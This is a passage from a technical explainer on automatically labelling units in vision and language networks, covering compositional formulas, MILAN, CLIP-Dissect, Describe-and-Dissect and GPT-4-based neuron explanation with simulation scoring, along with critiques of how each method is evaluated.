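This is higher than I/U whenever a/b is higher than I/U. At an IoU of 0.06, the new concept needs only slightly more than six pixels where the unit fires for every hundred where it doesn't. The unit would still have to fire on the concept's pixels about eleven times as often as on pixels in general. But the search can pick from more than a thousand concepts, and the unit may well fire on fewer than 10% of the pixels that the chosen one adds.

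The same threshold applies in reverse to exclusions, so removing a concept with AND NOT raises the score if it takes away fewer than about six firing pixels for every hundred non-firing ones. This is why many of the formulas end in long lists of exclusions. For unit 0, "reception OR work surface OR bar" raises the IoU from 0.075 to 0.106. Adding seven more concepts, including the exclusion of bottles and drawers, raises it only to 0.107.

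The gain shows that most units fire on several annotated concepts far more often than chance would predict, which a single name leaves out, but not that those concepts have anything in common. Unit 16's IoU rose from 0.031 to 0.112, about the same proportional increase as unit 106's, but its formula combines skating rinks and gyms with windmills and a subway corridor, and Mu and Andreas classified it as polysemantic. The score does not distinguish the two units. The figure of 69% of units with a meaningful combination comes from the researchers' own inspection.

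A concept can score high even if it is irrelevant to the network. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird species classifier on ordinary scenes and found an IoU of 0.328 with "pool table", although the network's bird photographs contain no pool tables.

Mu and Andreas also point out that formulas are more specific to individual units. Among single names, 42% went to only one unit, and 15 different units were all called "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique, and with ten all of them were. They take this as evidence that the units are specialised, but it is weak evidence because, with billions of formulas available, even two very similar units would usually get different ones.

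A reasonable test of whether a long disjunction explains a unit is whether we can use it to predict the unit's response to cases it doesn't name. From the label "sports fields", we can predict that unit 106 would fire on a hockey pitch even if the dataset had contained no hockey pitches. We can't predict this from the list of eight places until we notice what they share. Where nobody can find anything in common, as with gyms and windmills, the disjunction is closer to a record of what the unit did on this dataset. Such a record can still be accurate, and for a polysemantic unit a list may be the only correct label. But each item then has to be justified separately, and we can't tell from one IoU for the whole formula which items are.

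Mu and Andreas didn't run two checks that would make the gain more informative. The first is to calculate the IoU on images the search hasn't used, where a formula that merely fits accidents of the dataset should do worse. The second is to run the same search on randomly rotated units, as Bau and colleagues did for single names, and see how much those units' scores rise.

La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting several measures alongside the IoU. Two of them, which they call detection accuracy and activation coverage, are the precision and recall defined earlier. Reporting both would at least show whether a longer formula covers more of the unit's firing or only excludes more pixels where the unit does not fire.

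### How good are the formulas that beam search finds?

The argument so far concerns the best possible formula, but beam search may not find it. It can reach "table AND dining room" only if "table" or "dining room" scores well enough alone to be kept after the first step. Tables are common in many rooms, so a unit that fires only on tables in dining rooms may match "table" poorly.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduces a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU up to a given length. It avoids testing most formulas by calculating limits on their scores from simple pixel counts. In the lamp example, the unit fires on 140 lamp pixels and 130 yellow ones. "Lamp OR yellow" can cover at most the 200 pixels on which the unit fires, and it must include at least the 2,370 yellow pixels on which the unit doesn't fire. Its IoU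 is therefore at most 200/(200 + 2,370), or about 0.08. "Lamp" alone already scores 0.15, so the search can rule out "lamp OR yellow" without comparing the images.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the score a formula could reach if the search extended it further. The algorithm always continues with the most promising candidate and discards any candidate whose upper limit is below a score that another is sure to reach. When no candidates remain, the best formula found is optimal.

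On Broden, this took about 96 minutes per unit for ResNet-18, roughly as long as the original beam search. Newer versions of beam search take about two minutes. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that testing every formula would take around 400 million hours.

They compared the optimal formulas with those from beam search in three scene classifiers, limiting formulas to a length of three. The beam kept five candidates, half as many as Mu and Andreas kept. The last two columns give the average IoU for the units on which the two methods disagreed.

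| Network | Formulas from beam search that were not optimal | IoU, beam search | IoU, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search therefore misses the best formula fairly often. It loses very little IoU when it does, but the label can change a lot. In each network, the two formulas contained different concepts in at least 73% of the cases where they disagreed. For unit 30 of ResNet-18, beam search chose three whole scenes: the inside of a balcony, a control tower and a small dining area. The optimal formula is "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", which raises the IoU from 0.088 to 0.100 and includes an object, the table, that is missing from the beam search formula.

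Beam search and the optimal search sometimes return formulas that have the same concepts and the same IoU but connect the concepts differently. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains none to support that. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes dining rooms only for flowers, and that exclusion can be confirmed from the images.

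A small difference in IoU can change how one interprets a unit. Beam search with five candidates labelled unit 39 "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.0435, which suggests that the unit detects bedding. The optimal formula, "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", has an IoU of 0.0466 and makes the unit look polysemantic. Mu and Andreas had found the same three concepts with their wider beam, in what appears to be the same network. A difference of 0.003 seems too small to settle whether the unit is coherent or polysemantic. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that quite different formulas can have nearly the same score, and suggest that such units may encode something too complex for a short formula. One of their proposed remedies is to report all the formulas whose scores are close to the best.

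## How did written descriptions replace a fixed list of concepts?

The unit that responds to vertical rails got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because nobody had annotated rails. A person who looks at the images it responds to can write "vertical rails". *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), a method that trains a model to write such phrases.

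Free text can also express relations that a formula over pixels can't. One unit in the study fires on grass near animals but not on other grass. The formula "grass AND animal" would cover almost no pixels, since hardly any pixel shows both.

### A captioner trained on human descriptions

MILAN represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask marking where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. Existing caption datasets were unsuitable for training because each caption describes a whole scene, while MILAN has to describe what the 15 marked regions have in common.

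Hernandez and colleagues collected written descriptions in a dataset called MILANNOTATIONS. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the 15 masked images for a unit and summarised the highlighted regions in one sentence. Three people described each of about 20,000 units, which gave some 60,000 descriptions. The units came from seven networks: four classifiers, two image generators and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a row of patches. The workers earned eight cents per description, a little under $5,000 in total.

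The researchers trained two models on these descriptions. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give the description d to the set of masked images E. A small language model, which takes no images as input, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d regardless of the unit.

### Why rare descriptions get a bonus

MILAN chooses the description with the highest *weighted pointwise mutual information*:

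wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The weight λ controls how much the second term counts. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary captioning, while setting it to 1 makes the score the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the description becomes given the images.

Suppose a unit fires on dogs' noses. The probabilities below are invented, and the last three columns give the score (in natural logarithms) for three values of λ.

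| Description | Probability given the images | Probability for any unit | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 | 0.69 |
| dog noses | 0.08 | 0.001 | −2.53 | −1.14 | 4.38 |
| noses dog | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | −7.60 | −4.84 | 6.21 |

Ordinary captioning ranks "animals" first, because people would write it slightly more often for these images. But across all units people write "animals" 50 times as often as "dog noses", so it is less informative about this one. Subtracting part of log p(d) corrects for that, and "dog noses" ranks first at λ = 0.2. At λ = 1 the garbled phrase ranks first, because the subtraction raises the score most for phrases people rarely write, including ungrammatical ones.

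Hernandez and colleagues found that the full subtraction discouraged common words such as "the" and produced clumsy descriptions, so they set λ to 0.2. They also compared only 50 candidates, which they found with a beam search for descriptions with a high p(d | E). At λ = 0.2, a description that is 50 times rarer than another can score higher only if it is at most 50^0.2, or about 2.2, times less likely given the images.

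### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data, labelled its units and compared the labels with people's descriptions using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The last column of the table gives the average agreement between people who described the same unit.

| Network and its training images | Formulas | Network dissection | Captioning alone (λ = 0) | MILAN | Between people |
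|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Hernandez and colleagues give two reasons why the formulas came last, even though a formula can express everything a single name can. In this comparison, network dissection took its concepts from several segmentation models with a large vocabulary, while the formulas had to use a fixed annotated dataset with fewer concepts. The formulas also tended to be complex, with up to two connectives, which made them less precise. A third reason is probably that a measure of similarity to English sentences gives a low score to anything that contains "AND NOT", whatever its content. The formulas' score of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that they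 were nearly always wrong.

The last column is more worrying because MILAN's descriptions agree with human descriptions better than the human ones agree with each other, and even network dissection comes close to human agreement or exceeds it. MILAN is unlikely to be better than a human at describing units. Its descriptions are shorter than the human ones (2.7 tokens against 4.5) and draw on about 1,000 different words instead of 4,600. A short, general phrase can resemble three quite different descriptions more than they resemble one another.

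In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) gave the same label, "depictions", to 103 units of ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS were similar. On average, this label was closer to the human descriptions than MILAN's labels were, by all three measures of similarity they tried. It also scored higher than the labels from CLIP-Dissect and from their own method, Describe-and-Dissect. They concluded that MILANNOTATIONS is too noisy a standard for comparing methods.

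This makes the 0.38 much less convincing. If a label that is the same for every unit can score well, a high score doesn't show that a label identifies what its unit responds to. Hernandez and colleagues themselves called the test a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

### Unfamiliar networks and wrong descriptions

MILAN is only useful if it works on networks that nobody has described, but its scores tend to fall on such networks. When Hernandez and colleagues trained and tested it on different units of the same image generator, it scored about 0.5. When they trained it only on classifiers and tested it on the generators, it scored 0.34. On the two versions of AlexNet, it scored 0.39 and 0.47 when trained on units from the same network, but 0.35 when trained only on units from ResNet-152. When trained on AlexNet and tested on ResNet-152, it scored 0.28, which is no worse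 than one of its two scores when trained and tested on ResNet-152.

The individual mistakes are easier to interpret than these averages:

- One unit's images include brass instruments, and a person described them as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". MILAN's description was "noodle dishes".
- For a unit that a person described as "sea life", MILAN produced "similar color patterns", which is vague enough to fit a great many units.
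- For a unit that fires on the crowd at sports events, MILAN produced "athletes". It had described the rest of the picture instead of the marked region.
- One description in the vision transformer reads "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", where the limit of 15 tokens cut it off.

Even so, written labels have the practical advantage of being searchable. Hernandez and colleagues labelled units in 12 classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces, and in classifiers of the same designs trained on ordinary photographs. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose" and inspected the matching units by eye. They found 213 face-selective units in the ordinary networks and still found 142 in the networks trained on blurred faces. They used the same kind of search to find text-detecting units and delete them from a classifier.

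### CLIP-Dissect

MILAN needs thousands of human descriptions before it can label its first new unit. CLIP-Dissect, the method that Oikarinen and Weng published in the same year, needs none, and no pixel masks either. It relies on CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns any image or text into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the text fits the image. CLIP-Dissect has three steps:

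1. Take a list of words and any collection of images, and use CLIP to score how well each word fits each image.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each image.
3. Choose the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words. Changing the list only means editing a text file.

The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the matching rule used in step 3. The researchers tested several rules on the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50, with the names of its classes as the word list. The best rule found the right name for 95% of the units, while cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, found it for only 15.9%. The researchers suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit.

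That rule is another version of weighted pointwise mutual information. CLIP supplies the probability p(t | x) that the word t describes the image x, and the rule multiplies these probabilities over the unit's top images. It estimates p(t) by averaging over the units in the layer, so a word that fits many units gets a lower score.

A plain product has a weakness, which is that a single image with a probability near zero rules out a word that fits all the others. CLIP-Dissect therefore treats it as uncertain whether an image really belongs to the unit's examples. If q is the probability that it does, the image contributes the factor

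1 + q(p(t | x) − 1)

The researchers let q fall from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. If the word doesn't fit the hundredth image at all, the factor is 0.03 instead of 0, so the word's score drops sharply but it can still be chosen as the label. For the top image the factor would be 0.002, a much heavier penalty. They set q to zero for images after the hundredth, so the label depends only on the ranking of the top 100, even though CLIP has scored the entire collection.

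CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes and the search for formulas took far more than 14 hours. For the output units, Oikarinen and Weng measured how close each label's meaning was to the true class name. CLIP-Dissect had an average similarity of 0.53 with the 20,000 common words, compared with 0.30 for network dissection and 0.28 for MILAN.

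CLIP-Dissect can even name things that are missing from the probing dataset. Using a collection of small images with no dogs or birds, it gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 output units for dogs and the correct species to 22 of 59 for birds. It labelled two heron units correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. For a hidden unit, whose correct label nobody knows, a label that names something absent from the images would be hard to check against them.

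In a Mechanical Turk study, raters scored how well the labels for hidden units matched each unit's top ten images, giving an average of 3.57 out of 5. Randomly chosen words scored 2.61, so the labels are clearly better than chance, but raters gave even random words scores well above the minimum.

CLIP-Dissect's main weakness is that it does not use information about where in the image a unit fires. It labelled a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra", and it failed to detect that another unit responds to white backgrounds. It also depends on what CLIP has learned, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images. The labels tended to match the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the rest of the top 5% were only slightly related to them.

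### Describe-and-Dissect

A single word is often too little for a unit in the middle of a network. Describe-and-Dissect writes phrases, as MILAN does, but it uses ready-made models and needs no training on descriptions of units. For each unit, it works as follows:

1. Cut out the regions of the top images where the unit is most active, and add these crops to the probing dataset. Select the pictures, whole or cropped, with the highest average activation.
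2. Have BLIP, an image-captioning model, describe each picture.
3. Have the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo simplify the captions and write five candidate labels for what most of them share.
4. Have Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw ten pictures of each candidate, and run all 50 through the network.
5. Rank the 50 pictures by the unit's activation. Choose the candidate whose best five pictures rank highest, while also taking into account how similar its pictures are to the original top images.

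Steps 4 and 5 test a label on pictures that weren't used to write it. In a case like the bird on a branch, generated pictures can show whether the bird or the branch activates the unit, as long as the generator doesn't add birds when asked for branches.

The test improves the labels only slightly, and most of their quality comes from the captions and the summary. Bai and colleagues had people rate labels for 200 units. GPT-3.5's first candidates averaged 3.84 out of 5, and the candidates selected by the test averaged 3.97.

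In a larger study on ResNet-50, raters gave Describe-and-Dissect 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67, MILAN 3.21 and network dissection 3.14. They picked the Describe-and-Dissect label as the best of the four in 51% of cases. The raters saw only the ten top images, so a label that was too broad could still score well. Bai and colleagues selected these images by average activation, and they acknowledge that peak activation would probably have been fairer to MILAN. They advise readers to treat such comparisons with caution.

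Describe-and-Dissect also reports a test on the output units of ResNet-50, where its method scored 0.46 for closeness to the class name and MILAN scored 0.28. The test left out CLIP-Dissect because its word list can contain the correct class name. But Oikarinen and Weng report a score of 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect with a list of common English words, using the same network and measure. A free description therefore isn't clearly better than a word from a list when a unit has a simple name.

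Some failures occur because the method turns pictures into text too early. For a unit that responds to line patterns hidden in natural scenes, the captions listed objects but left out the lines. Other labels are too vague, such as "patterned items" for a unit with no clear theme. The method is also slow, at about 39 seconds per unit. At that rate, it would take about 42 hours to label the 3,904 units in the five layers that CLIP-Dissect labelled in four minutes.

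### What each method still fixes in advance

None of these methods needs a list of annotated concepts to label a new unit, but each still has limits that somebody set beforehand.

| Method | Source of the label | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | Annotated concepts | The concepts and their masks |
| MILAN | A captioner trained on descriptions of units | The training descriptions |
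| CLIP-Dissect | A list of words | The list, and what CLIP can recognise |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions summarised by a language model | The captioner, the language model and the image generator |

MILAN's descriptions are limited by the subjects its training covers. Oikarinen and Weng tested a version trained only on units from scene networks, and it poorly described units for spiders in an object classifier.

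CLIP-Dissect's labels depend on the list of concepts it chooses from. On the output units of ResNet-50, with the same method and images, the closeness of the labels to the class names was 0.42 when the list was Broden's concepts, 0.53 when it was 20,000 common words, and 0.97 when it was the class names themselves. Most of the errors with common words therefore came from the list. For a hidden unit, nobody knows which list would be right.

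The ready-made models in Describe-and-Dissect are easier to replace. Bai and colleagues found that replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo raised the labels' similarity to the class names from 0.14 to 0.45. They tested only 26 output units, though, and GPT-3.5 did far worse on these than on the whole layer. A newer captioner, BLIP-2, mostly led to similar labels but sometimes missed simple visual features that BLIP had caught. Recent vision-language models can do both the captioning and the summarizing. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses them to propose labels for convolutional channels and sparse-autoencoder features.

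Other methods revise labels or look for counter-evidence. FALCON also uses similar images that barely activate the unit, and MAIA gives a language model tools to run its own experiments. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 1,000 class names of ImageNet and has a language model propose ten more labels, one at a time. After each proposal, the model receives a measure of how strongly generated pictures of that label activated the unit. This process changed one unit's label from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, the winning label was a new one for 25% of the units and a class name from the starting list for the rest. These figures come from late layers, mostly of networks trained on ImageNet or on scenes, where such a list should do fairly well.

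The same study compared the older methods, and their ranking depended on the measure. On CoSy, a benchmark that tests labels on generated images, CLIP-Dissect beat Describe-and-Dissect in all four convolutional networks. (A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results on the two transformers.) Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute Describe-and-Dissect's lower scores to the cropping, which they think produces misleading pictures and overly broad captions. When they measured how well each label predicted its unit's activations across a whole dataset, Describe-and-Dissect beat CLIP-Dissect in all four networks, but no method's average correlation reached 0.1.

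## How does GPT-4 explain a neuron and score the explanation?

A correct label should help someone predict when the unit fires. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) turned this into a scoring method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of a neuron, then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. The researchers scored explanations this way for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

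GPT-4 served as both *explainer* and *simulator*. The explainer received the neuron's activations and wrote a sentence about them. The simulator received that sentence and a new text, but no activations.

### What the explainer sees

Bills and colleagues ran tens of thousands of short text excerpts through GPT-2 XL, recorded each neuron's activation on every token, and picked the excerpts that activated it most. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts with one token per line, each followed by its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt also contained a few worked examples for other neurons.

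Published accounts give different numbers for the text excerpts used. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, with the top five shown to the explainer. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report 50,000 excerpts, with the top 20 shown. Five is more plausible for the number shown. Lee and colleagues, who reran the original code, found that the list format takes four times as many tokens as the plain text. Twenty excerpts would need about 5,100 tokens in that format, but the average prompt had only 2,338, including worked examples. By either count, GPT-4 receives less than 0.05% of the excerpts, all from the top of the neuron's range.

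### Simulated activations and their correlation with the truth

The simulator gets the explanation and a text in which the word "unknown" stands in for every activation. At each token, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10. The simulated activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives 0 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 10% and 8 a probability of 30%, the simulated activation is 0.7 + 2.4 = 3.1. One pass through the text yields the values for all its tokens, which takes much less compute than a separate request for each.

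The *simulation score* is the ordinary correlation coefficient. If s is the simulated and a the true activation of each token, and s̄ and ā are their averages, then

r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Suppose a neuron fires on "violin" and "piano" in the sentence "She sold the violin but kept the old piano". The table shows what a simulator might predict from three different explanations. All the numbers are invented.

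| Token | True activation | "musical instruments" | "violins" | "things people own or sell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| violin | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| piano | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

For "musical instruments", the average simulated activation is 16/9 and the average true one is 5/9. The numerator is 31.1 and the two sums in the denominator are 99.6 and 10.2, so r = 31.1/√(99.6 × 10.2), or about 0.98. The simulated values are much larger than the true ones, but this doesn't lower the score because correlation ignores scale. The simulator has no information about how large a neuron's activations get, so it only has to get their relative sizes right.

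"Violins" doesn't cover the piano but still scores 0.81, because the largest activation affects the score most. The third explanation is far too broad but also scores fairly well, because both instruments are things people own. One sentence is too little text to separate these explanations. Bills and colleagues pooled the tokens of several excerpts that the explainer hadn't seen and calculated one correlation over all of them.

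### Why random text was hard to use

Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons why random text works badly for scoring explanations, although it is the kind of text the neuron normally processes.

Most neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens have only about a 6% chance of containing such a token. In the other 94% of cases, the true activations are all close to zero, and the correlation depends on small fluctuations that explanations aren't meant to describe. To produce a reliable score, GPT-4 would have to simulate the neuron's activations on a great deal of text.

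The other reason is that many neurons are polysemantic. A short explanation may describe the strongest activations correctly but still score badly on random text, where the neuron also fires on other things. Bills and colleagues wanted to know how well their method would work if someone found units with a single meaning.

They therefore also scored explanations on a mix of top-activating and randomly drawn excerpts, called *top-and-random sampling*. The top excerpts guarantee some firing to predict. The random ones lower the score of explanations that are too broad. For example, "things people own or sell" would lead the simulator to predict activations all through an excerpt about shopping, where the violin neuron does not fire. Scores from this mix are higher than scores from random text, partly because explanations that are right only about the strongest activations do better on the mix.

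### Most explanations scored poorly

OpenAI states in its summary of the work that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report an average score of 0.151 in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. An explanation with that score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the neuron's activations (the square of the correlation).

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but said that most of these neurons are not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), a later audit, puts the well-explained share at 0.6%, which would be about 1,800 neurons, and finds that even these explanations are far from faithful.

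A score may be low because the explanation is wrong, because no short sentence can describe what the neuron does, or because the simulator misapplies a good explanation. There is some evidence for each of these. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 missed things that a sentence could express. Larger explainers also did better, although Atkinson and Feucht describe this improvement as slow. They report that simulators improved with size too, but that even the best one was worse than a human.

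The choice of model to explain affected scores more. Scores were lower in GPT-2's later layers, and they fell steeply as Bills and colleagues moved to larger models. OpenAI suggests that larger models may score lower because later layers are harder to explain. The drop is a problem for the method because OpenAI eventually wants to check the largest models for safety problems. Neurons scored somewhat higher in models trained with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its activation.

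People preferred the explanations with higher scores, which is some evidence that the score measures something useful to a reader. Correlation was also a reasonable substitute for a test that takes more work to run, in which the simulated activations are put back into GPT-2.

The data contain one known error, which probably matters little. In August 2023 OpenAI disclosed that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of the activation function. The recorded activations in the smallest GPT-2 model were off by a median of 0.009, and by more than 0.17 in only one case in a thousand, according to the copy of this notice on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

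### Comparison with a table of words

A neuron that always fires on the same few words can be explained without a language model. To check how much the explanations add, Bills and colleagues built a *token lookup table* for each neuron. The table lists the neuron's average activation on every token, and that average is the predicted activation wherever the token appears in a new text. They also had GPT-4 write explanations from the table's highest entries, without seeing the tokens in context.

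If the violin neuron ignores context, its table would contain 3 for "violin" and 2 for "piano". The table would then predict the example sentence perfectly and beat the explanation "musical instruments". But the explanation gives some idea of how the neuron would respond to a rare instrument that wasn't in the data, and the table doesn't.

The comparison is most useful for finding neurons that the table predicts badly, because such neurons must depend on context. Bills and colleagues used it to find many of their more interesting examples, including neurons for similes. The word "like" is the same token in "he fought like a lion" and "I like tea", so the table gives it the same value in both.

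### Counterexamples and better directions

The researchers noticed early on that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad, as one would expect when a labeller sees only top-activating examples.

To deal with this, Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples to its own explanation, ran them through GPT-2, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the activations. For the violin neuron, GPT-4 might propose sentences about trumpets and drums. If the neuron didn't activate on them, GPT-4 could narrow "musical instruments" to "instruments with strings", which still covers the piano. These revisions raised the scores. Such experiments take little effort, and with them the explainer no longer depends entirely on the excerpts that happened to come up in the data.

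A different approach was to keep the explainer and change the unit. Network dissection had already compared single neurons with random directions, and found that the random ones matched fewer concepts. Bills and colleagues instead searched for directions (weighted sums of a layer's neurons) with good explanations. The search starts from random weights and alternates between two steps:

1. Explain the direction as if it were a neuron, and simulate its activations from the explanation.
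2. Keep the simulated activations fixed and adjust the weights to increase the correlation between them and the direction's true activations.

After the first step fits the sentence to the unit, the second step adjusts the weights so that the unit matches the sentence better. This is possible because the correlation is a smooth function of the weights once the simulated values are fixed, so one can calculate which small change in each weight would raise it.

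In layer 10, the directions found this way had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht note that 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons that the original method explained. The explainer and simulator therefore can't be the only cause of the low scores, because the same models did well when given better units.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the neurons, though, because the search selected directions for their scores, and the neurons were only trained to predict text. With 6,400 weights to adjust, it isn't surprising that some combination fits a given sentence quite well. The result shows that directions with good explanations exist, but not that GPT-2 uses them for anything.

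### Simpler prompts

The list of tokens and numbers is awkward to read, even for a person. Lee and colleagues tried four other formats. "Summary" shows the plain text followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron strongly. "Highlight" puts square brackets around these tokens in the text. "Highlight Summary" does both, and the fourth format adds the activation values of the highlighted tokens.

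The researchers tested each prompt with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the explainer. They could no longer access GPT-4's probabilities, which simulation requires, so they used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Five of the researchers also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Human rating, GPT-3.5 | Human rating, GPT-4 |
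|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight Summary | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Highlight Summary with values | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5, every new prompt beat the original, and Summary was best. With GPT-4, the differences were not statistically significant, so the main benefit there is the shorter prompt. Adding the activation values to Highlight Summary didn't help, and with GPT-3.5 it made the explanations worse.

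In the table, GPT-3.5 with the Summary prompt had a clearly higher simulation score than GPT-4 with any prompt. The human ratings point slightly the other way, and for the original prompt they favour GPT-4 by a wide margin. This disagreement may not mean much, because the two explainers worked on different random samples of neurons and raters compared only explanations from the same explainer. A GPT-3.5 simulator may simply work better with explanations written by GPT-3.5.

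A second result also suggests that the choice of simulator matters. Half of Lee and colleagues' test neurons had scored above 0.35 in the original study. When they repeated the original prompt with GPT-4 on such neurons, the average was only 0.228. Part of this drop is expected, because choosing neurons for their high scores also selects for luck, and the original explanations had gone through extra refinement. But the simulator was also weaker, and scores from different simulators are not comparable.

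Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the units of language models, still uses the original prompt to generate its *oai_token-act-pair* explanations, but with newer models such as GPT-4o.

### SASC

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) proposed Summarize and Score (SASC), a method that doesn't use a simulator, in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, the same month as Bills and colleagues proposed theirs. SASC works for anything that turns a text into a single number, including a neuron (after averaging over the tokens) or a model of how a spot in the brain responds to language.

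The first step is to run every three-word phrase from a collection of texts through the unit. GPT-3 sees 30 phrases drawn at random from the top 50, and writes five candidate explanations. For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten unrelated ones. The score is

(average activation on fitting sentences − average activation on unrelated sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's activations on the original texts. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

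This score is related to precision but does not measure anything like recall, so a label that is too narrow, such as "violins" for a unit that fires on all instruments, can get the highest score. The simulation score at least includes excerpts that the explanation might not cover.

Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 artificial units with known meanings, such as "related to math". SASC recovered the meaning of 88% of them. Without the scoring step, its first candidates were right 75% of the time. When the researchers added strong noise to the activations, accuracy was 68% with scoring and 46% without, so testing candidates on new sentences helps most when the top phrases are unreliable. With phrases from an unrelated collection of texts, SASC's accuracy was 67%. Atkinson and Feucht point out that the 88% may overstate SASC's accuracy, because the phrases in that test came from a dataset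 about the topic it had to identify.

The errors were often near misses, such as "negative language and criticism" for a unit whose topic was "derogatory". Others missed the topic entirely, such as "language" for "ungrammatical". Three words may be too few to show that a sentence is ungrammatical.

Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to BERT, an earlier language model, using directions learned from its activations in place of single neurons. They compared 31 of the explanations with ones people had written in a previous study. SASC's explanation scored higher in 61% of cases, and its average score was 1.6σ, against 1.0σ for the human explanations. The comparison favours SASC, because it picks its explanations for this score and the people hadn't tried to maximise it. In some pairs the human explanation looks more informative. For example, one person wrote "Unit exchange with parentheses",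 as in a distance given in miles and then in kilometres, where SASC wrote "names of places, people, or things".

As in GPT-2, scores fell in deeper layers. The explanations still had some practical value. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on these directions to sort news headlines by topic, 96% of the explanations for the most important directions were relevant to the task. When the task was sorting tweets by emotion, only 35% were relevant.

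### Training the explainer and the simulator

All these methods used ready-made language models. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, trained models specifically for explaining and simulating, and used them to label all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative or strongly positive activations, so each neuron got two sets of explanations, one for each sign. One neuron, for example, activates positively on mentions of the east coast and the eastern Sierra, and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

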